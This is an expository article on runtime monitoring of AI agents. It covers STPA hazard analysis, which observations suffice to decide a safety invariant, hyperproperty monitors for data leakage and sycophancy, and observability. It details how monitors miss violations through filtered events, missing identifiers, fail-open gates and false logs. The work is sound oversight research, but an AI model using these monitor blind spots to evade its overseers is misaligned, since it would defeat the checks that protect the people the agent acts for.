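# What runtime monitors can observe when safety invariants are stated over real-world states

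## Process states, hazards and what a runtime monitor does

A runtime monitor is a program that observes another system while that system runs and checks whether a stated condition holds. Engineers have long used runtime monitors on distributed and safety-critical software, and have more recently begun to use them on AI agents. In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a payment interface, a calendar or a database.

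A safety condition can concern the agent's actions ("no payment above 10,000") or the state of the world that those actions change ("enough cash remains for payroll"). The process state is the actual state of the part of the world the agent acts on, whether or not anyone records it. An invariant is a condition on the process state that must hold at every moment. Monitors receive log entries, sensor readings and tool replies rather than the process state itself, so an invariant protects people only to the extent that this data shows whether it holds.

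### Losses, hazards and the control loop

Much of the vocabulary comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for working out how a system could cause harm before it does. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) begins with losses, which can involve anything stakeholders value, such as a life, an aircraft, a mission or sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. For example, a release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant is a hazard. Whether it kills anyone depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which the plant's engineers can't control, so the analysis aims to prevent the release, which they can. A hazard must also be a state the system should never enter. Aircraft have to fly, so "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though a flight can end in a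 loss. A process state that fits this definition of a hazard is a hazardous state.

STPA describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. The controller uses a process model, its stored picture of the process's state, to choose its actions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) points out that an AI system can be either the controller or the controlled process. For example, an agent that pays invoices is a controller of the firm's finances and a controlled process for whoever supervises it.

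Accidents can happen when the process model does not match the actual process. The Mars Polar Lander had to shut down its descent engines at touchdown, which it detected with sensors on its legs. The sensors produced the same signal when the legs unfolded in the air, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the planet. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, breaks such a case into steps: the feedback indicates touchdown, the process model becomes "on the ground", the command is to disable the thruster, and the lander crashes. Leveson and Thomas also describe the opposite error, in which the software missed a real landing. An aircraft's wheels hydroplaned on a very wet runway, so the signals the software used to infer a landing did not appear. The software kept the pilots from using the thrust reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Leveson and Thomas attribute both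 accidents to flawed system design, not to the failure of any single component.

### Constraints on actions and constraints on states

Leveson and Thomas tell the analyst to "simply invert the condition" to turn a hazard into a safety constraint. If the hazard is that aircraft violate minimum separation, the constraint is that aircraft must maintain it. The constraint doesn't refer to a pilot or a command, because a hazard is unsafe "regardless of the cause". They wait until later in the analysis to derive constraints on what a particular controller may do, such as a rule that the automatic brake must not engage during a normal takeoff.

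Consider an agent that pays a firm's invoices. The loss is that staff go without their wages. The hazard is that the firm cannot meet payroll, and inverting it gives the invariant that enough cash remains for payroll. A designer might instead constrain the agent's actions by capping each payment at 10,000. Suppose the account holds 120,000 and payroll will take 80,000 at the end of the week. Five invoices of 9,000 each pass the cap but leave 75,000, which is 5,000 too little. One invoice of 30,000 fails the cap, although paying it would leave 90,000, which is enough for payroll.

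The designer can patch the rule by capping the week's total at 40,000, so that the agent alone can no longer exhaust the payroll money. But the bank may collect a loan instalment of 15,000 in the same week, or a colleague may pay a supplier by hand, and no rule about the agent's payments covers either. Designers like state constraints because many sequences of actions and outside events lead to the same bad state, and it is easier to describe that state once than to foresee all the sequences.

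There is some evidence that checking actions one at a time and blocking the unsafe ones is not enough to get tasks finished safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification, verification and enforcement methods, cites results in which enforcement intercepted up to 94% of individually unsafe actions, yet agents completed less than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. An agent that stops halfway through a task also fails that test, though it may have harmed nobody, so the second figure does not measure how often agents cause harm.

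In practice the two kinds of constraint overlap. Leveson and Thomas require the analyst to state the context that makes each control action unsafe, and that context must be the actual state, whatever the controller's process model contains. For example, braking is dangerous during takeoff but necessary on landing. The rule "Do not pay an invoice if the payment would leave less than payroll" likewise restricts an action based on a state. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates of this kind for tool-using agents. They are small Python predicates that take a tool call's arguments and the contents of a database, and can block the call before it executes. If the database is wrong or incomplete, the gate's decision can be wrong too.

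*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) contrasts STPA-derived safety contracts, which require someone to list the hazards at design time, with policies that software evaluates over live system state. The difference seems smaller than the paper suggests, because whoever writes a policy over live state must still think of the hazards in advance to specify which states it forbids. Live evaluation supplies fresh values for the policy's variables, and those values come from records.

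To enforce a state constraint, someone must know the state. A monitor can check a cap on payments using only the payment request, which the agent has to submit anyway. To check the payroll invariant, it needs to know the cash available, the wages due and whatever other money will move before payday, and calculating this has its own difficulties.

Inverting a hazard produces a constraint but does not make it checkable. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI laboratory. One of their hazards is that safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the deployed model. Inverted, it requires safeguards to match or exceed those capabilities at all times. This constraint is well formed, but a monitor cannot check it because no instrument measures a model's actual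 capabilities.

Even a physical constraint can be hard to check. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a set of workshop slides from Amazon Robotics, requires a warehouse robot to stay further from any human than its braking distance. The robot scans its surroundings with a laser 30 times a second. Negri lists ways in which its picture of the warehouse could still be wrong. In several of them, every part of the robot works as designed. A second robot passes and hides a person for 67 milliseconds. A change of lighting lowers recognition accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. Running 50 robots on a system designed for 20 raises the delay from 22 to 180 milliseconds, during which a robot at its top speed of two metres a second travels 36 centimetres. These are worked scenarios for a design still in development, not incident statistics.

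### From process state to response

Getting from the process state to a response takes five steps. Someone or something records the state, and part of that record reaches the monitor as an observation. Software reduces the observation to the variables the invariant uses. The monitor computes a verdict from them, and a response follows.

| Link | In the payroll example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
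| Process state to record | Money leaves the firm and the bank posts an entry | Nobody records the change, the entry comes late, or a correct entry misleads |
| Record to observation | The monitor receives payment requests and selected ledger fields | A payment bypasses the monitored interface, or a filter drops a field that matters |
| Observation to abstract variable | Software computes one number, cash minus wages due | The sum leaves out a pending payment or mixes two accounts |
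| Abstract variable to verdict | The monitor returns satisfied, violated or undecided | The condition is wrong, or the monitor runs out of time |
| Verdict to response | The payment interface releases or holds the payment | The verdict comes after the money has gone, or the block does not take effect |

The observation function determines what the monitor receives for each process state or history of events. The abstraction function maps detailed states or events to the few variables in the invariant.

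At the first link, an accurate reading can still mislead. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft whose wheels lock while it is moving. The sensor correctly reports a wheel speed of zero, but a controller that takes this to mean the aircraft has stopped is wrong. Similarly, a bank balance that is correct at nine in the morning can mislead if a large payment instruction went out at eight.

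A record of the agent's actions also cannot replace a record of the process. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitoring loop in which the monitor appends each new event to the trace of earlier events and evaluates each safety property against the trace. It intervenes if it finds a violation and increments a watchdog counter if the result is inconclusive. The events come from a tamper-evident store of all the agent's actions, which the paper treats as a complete and trustworthy record of the agent's behaviour. That may well be right, but the store still does not include the loan instalment, because the agent did not pay it.

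Ferrando (2026) tests the later links experimentally. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* presents AgenticRV, an architecture that connects different monitors to one agent. In one test, a report about an incident could go out only after approval for that same incident. The scripted runs contained eight reporting requests, six unsafe and two safe. With the full view, the monitors blocked the six and released the two. Ferrando then erased the field that ties each event to its incident. The monitors accepted approval for one incident as approval for another, and one unsafe report went out. In a third configuration, the monitor received events from the tool protocol but none from the agent framework, where the approvals were recorded. It blocked all eight requests, including the two safe ones. The runs are too few and too artificial to give error rates, but they show that a narrowed observation function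 can produce missed violations or false alarms, depending on what it leaves out. An observation is sufficient if histories that look the same under it always require the same verdict, and neither narrowed view meets that condition.

The abstraction function can produce a wrong value even when the monitor receives every event. In another of Ferrando's tests, a monitor received a true-or-false value for whether a report contained a secret, instead of the text itself. On one path the value was wrong, and the monitor permitted the report. A second monitor, which read the text, caught the secret. Filtering events can also make a monitor misjudge time. A rule in the same test accepted an approval only if it came within the last six steps, and the monitor counted only the steps it received. If a designer filters out diagnostic events as irrelevant, the monitor undercounts the steps and can accept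 an expired approval.

The last link determines whether a correct verdict prevents anything. Ferrando proves that a monitor keeps all completed effects within a safety rule under four conditions: every effect passes through a point where software can hold it, decisions and effects happen one at a time, the gate rejects every effect that would break the rule, and a rejection or monitor failure stops the operation. Many deployments could fail to meet the last condition by "failing open", which means letting an operation proceed when no usable verdict arrives.

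Payments must be checked and made one at a time. Suppose the account holds 95,000, payroll is 80,000, and two payments of 9,000 come up at the same moment. Each check reads 95,000, computes a remainder of 86,000 and passes, but together the payments leave 77,000, less than payroll requires. The loan instalment never passes through a point where the monitor could hold it. If the instalment causes a violation, the monitor can detect it, and perhaps hold back the agent's other payments, but cannot prevent it.

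### From a hazard to rules a program can enforce

Designers who start from a hazard often end up writing rules about actions. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) work through an example, from hazard to rules, with a calendar agent. The agent resolves scheduling clashes using three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when they already have a work meeting with Bob. With the user's consent, the agent moves the meeting to three o'clock, but its email telling colleagues about the change also discloses the appointment.

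Doshi and colleagues adapt the steps of STPA to this agent. They list the stakeholders and what each values, then define losses as harm to those values. The user values privacy and the other attendees value timely news, so the losses are a leak of private information and a delay in receiving news. Next they identify system behaviours that would lead to these losses, such as including private information in an email, and write two requirements. The first is that notification emails shall contain only essential event details unless the user authorises more, and the second is that the agent shall promptly notify all attendees of a change.

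A program cannot check a word like "essential", so each requirement goes through one more translation:

- The privacy requirement becomes a rule about data labels. The details of an event are private to everyone who does not attend it, information derived from private information inherits at least the same restriction, and no email may carry data that is private to its recipient. Bob does not attend the medical appointment, so its details may not flow into a message to Bob, however the model words them.
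- The notification requirement becomes a rule about tool order. Directly after each call that updates an event, there must be one email call for every attendee.

Software outside the agent would intercept each tool call and apply these rules. It would deny some flows of data, require others, allow safe ones without asking the user, and refer doubtful ones to the user. The tools themselves would supply the labels through an extension of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues built a model in Alloy, a language whose analyser checks all runs up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found runs that leaked private data into an external email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and email the participants. The result applies only to a small model, and the engine that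 would intercept real calls was still a plan.

The privacy hazard, written as a process state, would be something like "a colleague has private information about the user". Neither rule mentions such a state, and no tool call reveals it. The rules instead check what software can read at the time of the call, namely a label, a recipient and the order of two operations. This gives a firm guarantee only if the labels are right. If the calendar marks the appointment as public, the email passes the check and Bob learns about the treatment. The notification rule has a similar gap, because an attendee who doesn't open the email until evening will still turn up at noon.

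## When observations are enough to decide an invariant

A monitor doesn't need any detail that never changes its verdict. For AI agents, Ferrando states the exact condition under which the remaining details are enough to decide the invariant. Control engineers have worked with versions of this condition for more than twenty years.

### The condition and its proof

Let a history be the sequence of events up to some moment, and let H be the set of histories that can occur in a given deployment. For a history h, write b(h) for the correct verdict and obs(h) for what the monitor has received. The observation function is sufficient if

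for all h and h′ in H: obs(h) = obs(h′) ⟹ b(h) = b(h′).

An exact monitor is a function m that maps every observation to the correct verdict, so that m(obs(h)) = b(h) for every h in H. Ferrando proves that such a function exists if and only if the condition holds.

Suppose an exact monitor m exists, and take two histories with equal observations. Since m receives the same input for both, it returns the same verdict for both. Both verdicts are correct because m is exact, so the correct verdict is the same for both histories, as the condition requires.

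Conversely, suppose the condition holds. For each observation w that can occur, pick any history h that produces w and set m(w) = b(h). The choice of h doesn't matter, because every history that produces w requires the same verdict. So m is correct on all of H.

An observation function is insufficient if any two possible histories produce the same observations but need different verdicts. Tripakis and Rudie (2021), in *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, give the same test for several observers who pool their records. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) gives a version for faults that allows for delay. Engineers cannot diagnose a fault if, however long they wait after it, some faulty run still produces the same observations as a fault-free run.

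Whether observations are enough depends on what the monitor has to decide. A monitor may only need to report whether the agent has broken a rule so far, and a "no" leaves open whether it will break the rule later. If the monitor must also distinguish "satisfied" from "undecided", its observations need enough detail to tell the two apart. A filter can remove that detail even if it keeps everything needed to detect violations.

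### An approval without its task

Ferrando's test, in which each incident report needs approval for that same incident, contains a counterexample of this kind. Consider two histories:

- Someone approves incident A, and the agent asks to send a report on A. The correct verdict is to permit it.
- Someone approves incident A, and the agent asks to send a report on B. The correct verdict is to reject it.

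Without the field that names the incident, both histories appear as "approval, report request". No monitor, however capable, can decide both cases correctly from this alone. If it permits the request, an unapproved report on B can go out, as happened in the test. If it rejects the request, which may be safer, it also blocks the approved report on A.

A designer can fix this by keeping the incident's identifier, or by running a separate monitor on each incident's events. The designer can safely omit some other details. If trusted software has checked the approver's credential and tied the approval to its incident, the monitor needs only a true-or-false value, not the credential. But to check a rule about where reports may go, the monitor needs the destination, or at least a reliable label for it.

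### Dropped events and rules that count steps

Filtering can also change what a rule means, as with Ferrando's six-step limit on approvals. The full rule lets an agent repair a live system only if it has an approval from the last six steps and a checkpoint, a saved copy to fall back on, from the last three. Ferrando tested approvals from one to eight steps old and checkpoints from one to five steps old. Given the full sequence of steps, the monitor permitted the repair exactly when both were within their limits.

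Once a filter removes diagnostic events, the monitor can't distinguish some requests it should reject from others it should permit. Suppose two histories both include a recent checkpoint. In the first, an approval is followed by three diagnostic events, three other steps, and then the repair request. The approval is seven steps old, so the monitor should reject the request. The second history is the same but has no diagnostic events, so the approval is four steps old and the monitor should permit the request. After filtering, the histories are identical, and the approval appears to be four steps old in both.

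The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) give an example in which an empty step is evidence of a fault. A system shows the same signal at every step, except that a fault blanks the signal once. An observer that receives every step, including the blank one, can infer the fault. If software deletes blank steps before they reach the observer, a faulty run shows the same unbroken sequence of signals as a healthy one. Bollig notes that an observer that doesn't receive blank steps may not know how many steps or how much time has passed.

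Software can drop the content of events and still keep a count of them. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) constructs monitors for event streams in which a count replaces the lost events. With a count, a monitor could decide the approval rule above if none of the lost events was an approval or a withdrawal of one. If the rule were stated in hours instead of steps, the monitor would need timestamps.

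### Cells of states that look alike

Producing the same observation is an equivalence relation, so it divides all possible histories, or all process states, into cells whose members look alike to the observer. An observation function is sufficient when no cell contains two states that require different verdicts. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, applies such partitions to the evaluation of AI systems and proves that anything an observer computes from what it perceives is constant within a cell.

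This example uses the payroll invariant again, with 80,000 due in wages. A pending payment is one that a colleague has ordered but the bank has not yet posted. The bank also sends an alert when cash minus pending payments falls below 60,000.

| State | Bank balance | Pending payments | Cash left | Alert | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95,000 | 0 | 95,000 | Off | Satisfied |
| 2 | 95,000 | 20,000 | 75,000 | Off | Violated |
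| 3 | 75,000 | 0 | 75,000 | Off | Violated |
| 4 | 75,000 | 20,000 | 55,000 | On | Violated |
| 5 | 120,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | Off | Satisfied |

A monitor that reads only the bank balance divides these states into the cells {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}. It can return "violated" for {3, 4} and "satisfied" for {5}, but it has to return "undecided" for {1, 2} because states 1 and 2 have the same balance and need different verdicts. This matches Bollig's definition of a monitor under partial observation, which gives a definite verdict only when every history consistent with its observations has that verdict.

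Adding an accounting dashboard that copies its balance from the bank leaves the cells unchanged. Adding the low-cash alert separates state 3 from state 4, but both are violations, and states 1 and 2 still look alike. Adding the list of pending payments separates states 1 and 2, so the monitor can decide the invariant in every state. The list alone would not be enough, because it groups state 1 with state 3 and state 2 with states 4 and 5.

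In Mahran's terms, two monitors together produce the overlay of their partitions, in which two states share a cell only if both monitors merge them. An added monitor makes the overlay finer only if it separates a pair of states that no existing monitor separates. To help decide a particular invariant, it must separate such a pair whose states need different verdicts, which the alert does not do. Mahran expects that two observers will usually each separate something the other merges, so a group can distinguish more pairs of states than any of its members. A duplicate sensor can still be worth having in case the original breaks, but then the designer is counting "sensor broken" as one of the states to distinguish.

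A designer can sometimes make a sensor sufficient by ruling states out. If the firm bars manual payments for the week, states 2, 4 and 5 cannot occur, and the bank balance is enough to decide the invariant. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) builds such assumptions into the monitor, and its experiments illustrate that they can produce earlier verdicts and let a monitor judge properties that involve unobservable events. But if a colleague pays by hand anyway, the assumption is false, the monitor returns "satisfied" in state 2, and no one can detect the mistake from its data.

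Missing data can make states look the same when a sensor would normally distinguish them. If the payments service is down and the software passes on an empty list, state 2 looks like state 1 again. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) describes the error as confusing the absence of a proposition with its negation, and represents missing information explicitly to avoid it. Here, the software would pass on one value for "list unavailable" and a different one for "no pending payments".

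### Observers that cannot pool their records

The overlay exists only if some program receives all the readings. Tripakis and Rudie show what can go wrong otherwise, using an abstract example that can be applied to approvals and payments. In a lawful history, one payment follows each approval, while an unlawful history has extra payments at the end. One observer sees only the approvals and another sees only the payments. A program with both logs can detect a violation by checking whether there are more payments than approvals.

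Neither observer can decide the invariant alone. If one approval is followed by two payments, the observer of approvals has one entry, which also fits a lawful history with one approval and one payment. The observer of payments has two entries, which also fit a lawful history with two approvals and two payments.

Tripakis and Rudie therefore define a stricter condition, "at least one can tell", which requires that for every possible history, at least one observer can determine from its own log whether the history is lawful. An algorithm can check this condition for systems with finitely many states. No algorithm can check in general whether the pooled logs would suffice, even though that is a weaker condition. The pooled problem is hard partly because separate logs do not record how their entries interleave. With only one observer, the two conditions are the same and can be checked.

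Letting the observers send short messages to a central decision-maker does not make the question easier. *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether messages from a fixed finite set can give the decision-maker enough information, even when each observer may choose its messages by any rule. Ferrando avoids the problem by assuming one central layer that delivers events to each monitor in order. Such a layer may not exist for an agent whose actions leave traces at a bank, a cloud provider and a mail server.

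### Properties that compare two runs

Some requirements, which computer scientists call hyperproperties, concern the relation between runs. Suppose an assistant serves several customers and must not let one customer's private data affect its answers to another. To find a violation, one would run the same request twice, changing only the other customer's data, and compare the answers. A single transcript can't show whether the system leaks, because a system that leaks and one that doesn't can both produce it.

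Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measured how much a single transcript can reveal in such cases. Let P₀ be the distribution of transcripts from clean runs and P₁ the distribution from leaking runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of clean transcripts the monitor approves and the share of leaking ones it blocks. For any monitor that reads one transcript,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

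TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to the same set of transcripts. The bound holds because a monitor that approves the set of transcripts A has balanced accuracy ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)], and the difference in brackets cannot exceed TV. When TV is 0, no monitor can do better than chance, and when it is 1, a perfect monitor exists. Unlike the sufficiency condition, which either holds or fails, the bound also covers transcripts that carry some evidence without being conclusive.

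In the experiments, a user asked for a piece of personal information and the assistant stated a value. There were 40 kinds of information, each with four interchangeable values. A fair coin decided which of two values belonged to the user and which to another customer, so the stated value did not indicate whose it was, and TV was exactly 0. Xu could then raise TV by making some leaks conspicuous, for example by having the assistant state a blood group when the user had asked for an address. Nine language models acted as monitors, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

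At TV = 0 all nine scored about 50%, the best possible result. At TV = 1 they averaged only 60.9%, while a 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged to the right field scored 100%. Adding one sentence that told the models to check for the right kind of value raised the average of seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%. It made no difference at TV = 0, as the bound requires. The bound applies to any monitor, but 60.9% is a poor guide to what a newer or better-instructed one would achieve, because these models are older and their scores depend heavily on the prompt.

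Xu also varied what the monitors received at TV = 0, and whether they had an explicit rule for comparing values:

| Information | Accuracy without a rule | Accuracy with a rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% (the monitor imagines a second run) |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One transcript and the user's true stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run did not help, because the value the models imagined matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. They usually repeated the value they had already been shown. When Xu let the models answer that the case could not be verified, which was the correct answer here, they did so 12.6% of the time.

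The remedy carries over less reliably than the limit. Xu repeated the test with sycophancy, where an assistant's judgement of a claim follows the opinion the user has expressed. Monitors given one transcript again performed at chance. With two runs and a rule, their average rose to 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%.

The same system may word its answer differently each time, so a designer who compares runs must still choose what to compare, that is, an observation function for pairs of runs. When monitors compared only the stated value, they reached 88.4% with two runs and 99.3% with four, but they caught only 1.4% of leaks that appeared in a passing remark elsewhere in the answer. When they treated any difference as suspicious, they caught 90.4% of those leaks but flagged 75.7% of clean traffic.

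People and models can easily misjudge whether two histories look alike, as happened with Xu's first version of the test. It used handwritten value pairs, and two language models certified all 40 cases as undecidable from one transcript. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that had a natural order, the other customer's value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could beat chance by treating large or late values as suspect. Xu replaced the pairs with the coin toss, which makes the transcripts indistinguishable by construction, and withdrew three earlier findings.

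It is easy to ask an assistant the same question again, but an agent that pays invoices cannot pay them again just to compare runs. It would need a copy of its environment that responds as the original does. Another approach is to construct the missing run from the specification. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the case in which a monitor receives a fixed number of runs in parallel from the case in which new runs keep arriving. When new runs keep arriving, a monitor can never declare a violation of the requirement that every run have a matching partner, because the partner may still arrive.

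*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) gives the monitor a generator, a function that constructs candidate partners. If the generator covers every partner the real system could produce and none of them matches, the violation is certain. If it also constructs runs the system could never produce, one of those may match and cause the monitor to miss a violation. The models in Xu's experiment had no such guarantee for the runs they imagined.

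### What the condition leaves open

Ferrando calls sufficiency "an information condition, not a monitor-synthesis algorithm". The proof uses one history for each observation but gives no method for finding that history or computing its verdict. Bollig shows that an algorithm can construct the monitor when the system has a finite-state model. A firm's finances or a population of users generally have no such model. Ferrando's software checks that a monitor's configuration is well formed, but a person must judge whether the monitor's observations are sufficient, and judge again whenever a filter changes.

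Testing the monitor's code does not answer that question either. Ferrando compared the monitor for the repair rule with an independent program on all 1,554 sequences of one to four events, and the two agreed on all 5,910 verdicts. This is good evidence that the monitor computes its rule correctly on short histories, but the comparison would have had the same result if a filter had removed the diagnostic events before they reached the monitor.

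The condition also does not establish that the recorded events are true. Ferrando's histories consist of events that software delivers, and the proofs assume that it delivers them correctly. If an approval tool logs an approval that nobody gave, the monitor's observations can be sufficient with respect to the log, but the report still goes out without approval. For an invariant over the process state, H has to contain both what happened and what was logged. A real approval and a falsely logged one then produce the same observation but need different verdicts, so the observation function that passed the test against the log fails it.

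## Inferring hidden states from observations over time

Two process states that produce the same reading now may produce different readings later. A monitor with a model of how the process changes can therefore use later readings to infer a state that no single reading shows. How well this works depends on the accuracy of the readings and on whether the model is correct.

### Two accounts and one total

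Control engineers call a process observable if a finite number of readings always determines its full internal state. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) gives the standard test for linear processes, in which each quantity in the next period is a weighted sum of the quantities now. Let the vector x hold the n hidden quantities and let y be the reading:

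xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ and yₜ = C xₜ.

The matrix A describes how the quantities change in one period, and C describes how they combine into the reading. The first reading gives the equation y₀ = C x₀, which usually has too many unknowns to solve. The next reading adds y₁ = CA x₀, the one after it adds y₂ = CA² x₀, and so on. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) uses equations of this kind to test whether a process is observable. Stacking the first n of them gives the observability matrix O, with rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹. The process is observable if and only if O has rank n, meaning that n of the stacked equations are independent. When the rank is lower, some different starting states produce the same readings forever, because O maps their difference to zero. *Reconstructing Quantum States and Expectations via Dynamical Tomography* (2025) uses this fact from control theory to study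 quantum measurements.

Suppose a firm has a current account and a savings account, and a monitor measures only their total balance. Then n = 2 and C = (1, 1). If neither balance changes on its own, A is the identity matrix, both rows of O are (1, 1), and O has rank 1. A transfer adds to one account what it takes from the other, so O maps the change to zero, and the monitor cannot detect the transfer however long it records the total.

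Now let the savings earn 1% per period. The rows of O become (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), which are independent, so the rank is 2 and the monitor can recover the split. The total rises from 120,000 to 120,400. Only the savings grow, so the increase of 400 must be 1% of them:

savings = 100 × (y₁ − y₀) = 40,000.

The factor of 100 also multiplies errors, so if the difference between the two readings is wrong by 1, the estimate of the savings is wrong by 100. An unexpected bank fee of 15 would lower the estimate to 38,500. The rank test does not measure this amplification, because it only determines whether a process is observable in principle.

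Waiting longer reduces the error in the estimate. Over 12 periods the savings grow by 12.7%, so an error of 1 in the difference becomes an error of about 8 in the starting balance. But the calculation then works only if nobody moves money for 12 periods. The accounts must also grow at different rates, because if both earned 1%, the rank would be 1 again.

A monitor doesn't need to know how the firm's money is split between its current and savings accounts if wages can be paid from either, because the total is enough to determine whether the payroll invariant holds. But if wages of 80,000 have to come from the current account, a transfer of 10,000 into savings can break the invariant without changing the total.

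Whether a nonlinear process is observable can depend on the state it is in. *Functional observability and subspace reconstruction in nonlinear systems* (2023) therefore defines observability locally, around a particular starting state. If the bank paid interest only on savings above 50,000, the monitor could calculate a savings balance of 60,000 from the interest. A balance of 40,000 would earn no interest, so the monitor could infer only that the savings were at most 50,000.

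### Keeping every state that fits

A set-based estimator tracks every state consistent with the model and the readings so far, rather than trying to identify the single true state.

Return to the firm with 95,000 in the bank and 80,000 in wages due on Friday. The model allows colleagues at most one manual payment this week. The payment is always 20,000, they order it on Monday or Tuesday, and the bank posts it two days later. As before, the balance minus pending payments must cover payroll, and the monitor reads the balance every evening. The estimator works as follows:

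1. Start with every state the process could be in. Before Monday there is one, "no payment ordered".
2. Apply every change that the model allows, including changes the monitor can't see. By Monday evening there are two candidates, "no payment ordered" and "payment ordered on Monday".
3. Work out which balance each candidate would produce and delete those that do not match the reading. On Monday both candidates produce 95,000, so both stay.
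4. Return the verdict that all remaining states share, or "undecided" if they differ. Then repeat from step 2 for the next reading.

The table shows the estimator's list of possible order dates through the week. The Thursday row applies if the balance was still 95,000 on Wednesday.

| Evening | Candidates before the reading | If the balance is 95,000 | If the balance is 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
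| Monday | None, Monday | None, Monday: undecided | No candidate fits |
| Tuesday | None, Monday, Tuesday | None, Monday, Tuesday: undecided | No candidate fits |
| Wednesday | None, Monday, Tuesday | None, Tuesday: undecided | Monday: violated |
| Thursday | None, Tuesday | None: satisfied | Tuesday: violated |

A balance of 75,000 on Wednesday also shows that the firm has been in violation since Monday, although the verdict was "undecided" at the time. A balance of 85,000 would not match any candidate on any evening, so the model would have to be wrong.

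### How long a fault can stay hidden

In this example a manual payment always shows up two days after the order. Bollig calls a system diagnosable with delay D if, whenever a hidden fault occurs, the observer can be certain of it within D steps. He compares systems that send the same normal signal until something goes wrong:

- One system sends one more normal signal after a fault and then a warning signal forever. The observer is certain of the fault after two steps.
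- Another goes on sending normal signals after a fault, so the observer never finds out.
- In another, the warning always comes, but any number of normal signals can precede it. The observer will find out eventually, and no one can promise by when.

For finite-state models, an algorithm can test in polynomial time whether a given delay of D steps is long enough to detect every fault. It searches for a faulty run that still looks like a fault-free one D steps after the fault.

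Bollig also proves that an observer who can always confirm a fault within D steps can always confirm the absence of a fault with the same delay. For example, a balance of 95,000 on Wednesday evening proves that nobody ordered a payment on Monday, but someone may have ordered one on Tuesday. This does not hold for several observers who judge separately, because every fault may alert one of them even though none can ever confirm that no fault has occurred.

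A bounded detection delay allows prevention only if the delay plus the time needed to respond is shorter than the time from the fault to irreversible harm. If the bank can recall a payment only until it posts, a monitor that detects the payment from the posted balance is too late to stop it. The firm still has until Friday to borrow 5,000, so it can avoid the loss even though it could not avoid the hazardous state. When an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the harm is immediately irreversible, so detection one step later can only limit the damage.

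To prevent a fault, an observer has to know about it beforehand. Bollig sketches a condition under which the observer knows that a fault is coming at least D steps before it occurs. A colleague's sudden decision to pay a supplier by hand would not meet this condition. For the agent's own actions, a monitor can instead try to forecast the effects of each proposed action before allowing it.

### Verdicts that may never come

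The estimator above evaluates whether the invariant holds now. Runtime verification more often evaluates the whole run, including its future. "Satisfied" then means every possible continuation of the run meets the requirement, and "violated" means none does. Either verdict is permanent as long as the model holds.

Under this definition, a monitor that sees every transaction but has no model can never return "satisfied" for "cash always covers payroll", because the money may run out tomorrow. It can return "violated" as soon as cash falls short. A model can make "satisfied" possible, for example if it specifies that the requirement ends on Friday.

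A requirement is monitorable if, after every possible history, some continuation would still lead to a definite verdict. Invariants are monitorable when the monitor observes everything, because every violation happens at a definite moment. "Every invoice is eventually paid" is not monitorable. The firm may still pay an overdue invoice, and a new invoice may arrive after that, so no finite log can prove or disprove the requirement. Changing it to "within 30 days" makes it monitorable. Hidden events can also make an invariant unmonitorable. In Bollig's system, which keeps sending normal signals after a fault, a monitor for "no fault ever occurs" returns "undecided" forever.

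Monitorability is a weak guarantee, since it requires only that a definite verdict remain possible. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, argue that even unmonitorable requirements can be worth checking, because some remain decidable after one opening event and become undecidable after another. They search the monitor's state graph for states from which it can reach no definite verdict. A monitor that enters one of these states stops and frees its memory and computing time, which can matter on a small robot. A safety monitor should not stop silently, but it could use the same search to distinguish "undecided so far" from "undecided for good". The operator would then know when to look for other evidence instead of waiting.

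### Estimating what happened in a gap

Monitors also miss events that they could have observed. Monitoring slows a program down, so engineers sometimes switch it off for short periods to keep the program on time. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) describes how to use a hidden Markov model to estimate what happened during these gaps. The model consists of hidden states, the probabilities of moving between them, and the probability of each observation in each state. Standard algorithms can learn these probabilities from complete traces.

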